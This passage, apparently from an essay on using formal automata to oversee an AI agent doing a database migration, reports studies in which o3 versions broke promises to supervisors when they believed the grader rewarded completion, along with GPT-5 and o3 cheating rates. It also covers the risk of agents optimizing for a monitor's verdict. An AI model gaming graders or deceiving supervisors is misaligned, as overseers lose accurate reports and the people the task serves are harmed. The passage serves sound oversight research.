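Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a change in what the model pursues. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. The documents taught one copy that its grader, the program that scores its work, rewards finishing the task, and the other that the grader rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a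 promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it thought would score well. Released models get safety training, so these rates don't describe them. For the migration, though, the result suggests that an agent trained on the automaton could learn to optimize for the monitor's verdict rather than the state of the records. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model behaves just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The company would see the difference only where the automaton's verdict differs from the overseer's intention, so it should keep some checks out of training and use them only for evaluation.

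Once an agent is trained, telling it its current state is less risky, because nothing rewards it for changing that state. It can also help. Zhang and Cao's team studied changing requests and found that a system that kept an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average score on one test set from 0.367 to 0.467. The list has to be current, or it will hold the agent to a goal the client has dropped.

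The wording of the next step can affect whether the agent cheats. "Next required event: *v*, which occurs when the comparison script reports no mismatches" could lead the agent to work on the script instead of the records. "Next, confirm that every customer's record is correct on the new server; if the script seems wrong, stop and say so" states the purpose and gives the agent an alternative to cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that a similar change of instructions cut GPT-5's cheating on self-contained problems from 92% to 1%, but o3's rate fell only from more than 85% to 33%.

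### The formalism trap

A deeper objection is that no list of events can fully express what the overseer means. Alamdari and colleagues raise it against their own method, calling it the "Formalism Trap," because a formal representation can fail to capture the full complexity of the social concept it stands for. In the migration, *n* means that customers received an email. The company arguably owes them a fair chance to understand what is happening to their data, but an email in a language they don't read would also produce *n*. Somebody also chose whose interests to write down without asking the customers.

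This difference becomes dangerous when people begin to treat the automaton as the task. If the screen shows "State $q_4$", the job looks finished and nobody asks about the invoices. A vague instruction at least makes it clear that the reader must use judgement. Alamdari and colleagues warn that overconfidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

An unwritten understanding also has gaps, but nobody can point to them. Anyone can see that the table has no event for other services on the server. After the invoicing failure, an engineer can add the missing rule and run it on stored traces of which resources the agent changed to find out which earlier jobs broke it. If the overseer had only told the agent to "migrate the database responsibly", they could disagree about whether it had done so, with no written rule to settle the question.

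This reply seems right to the extent that someone inspects the specification, and it works better for missing services than for fairness. An engineer can correct an omission once someone notices it, but a customer who couldn't read the email may never complain. The approval should therefore include a short, plainly worded list of what the automaton doesn't check, such as the clarity of the emails and the condition of other services, and name the person who will check them.
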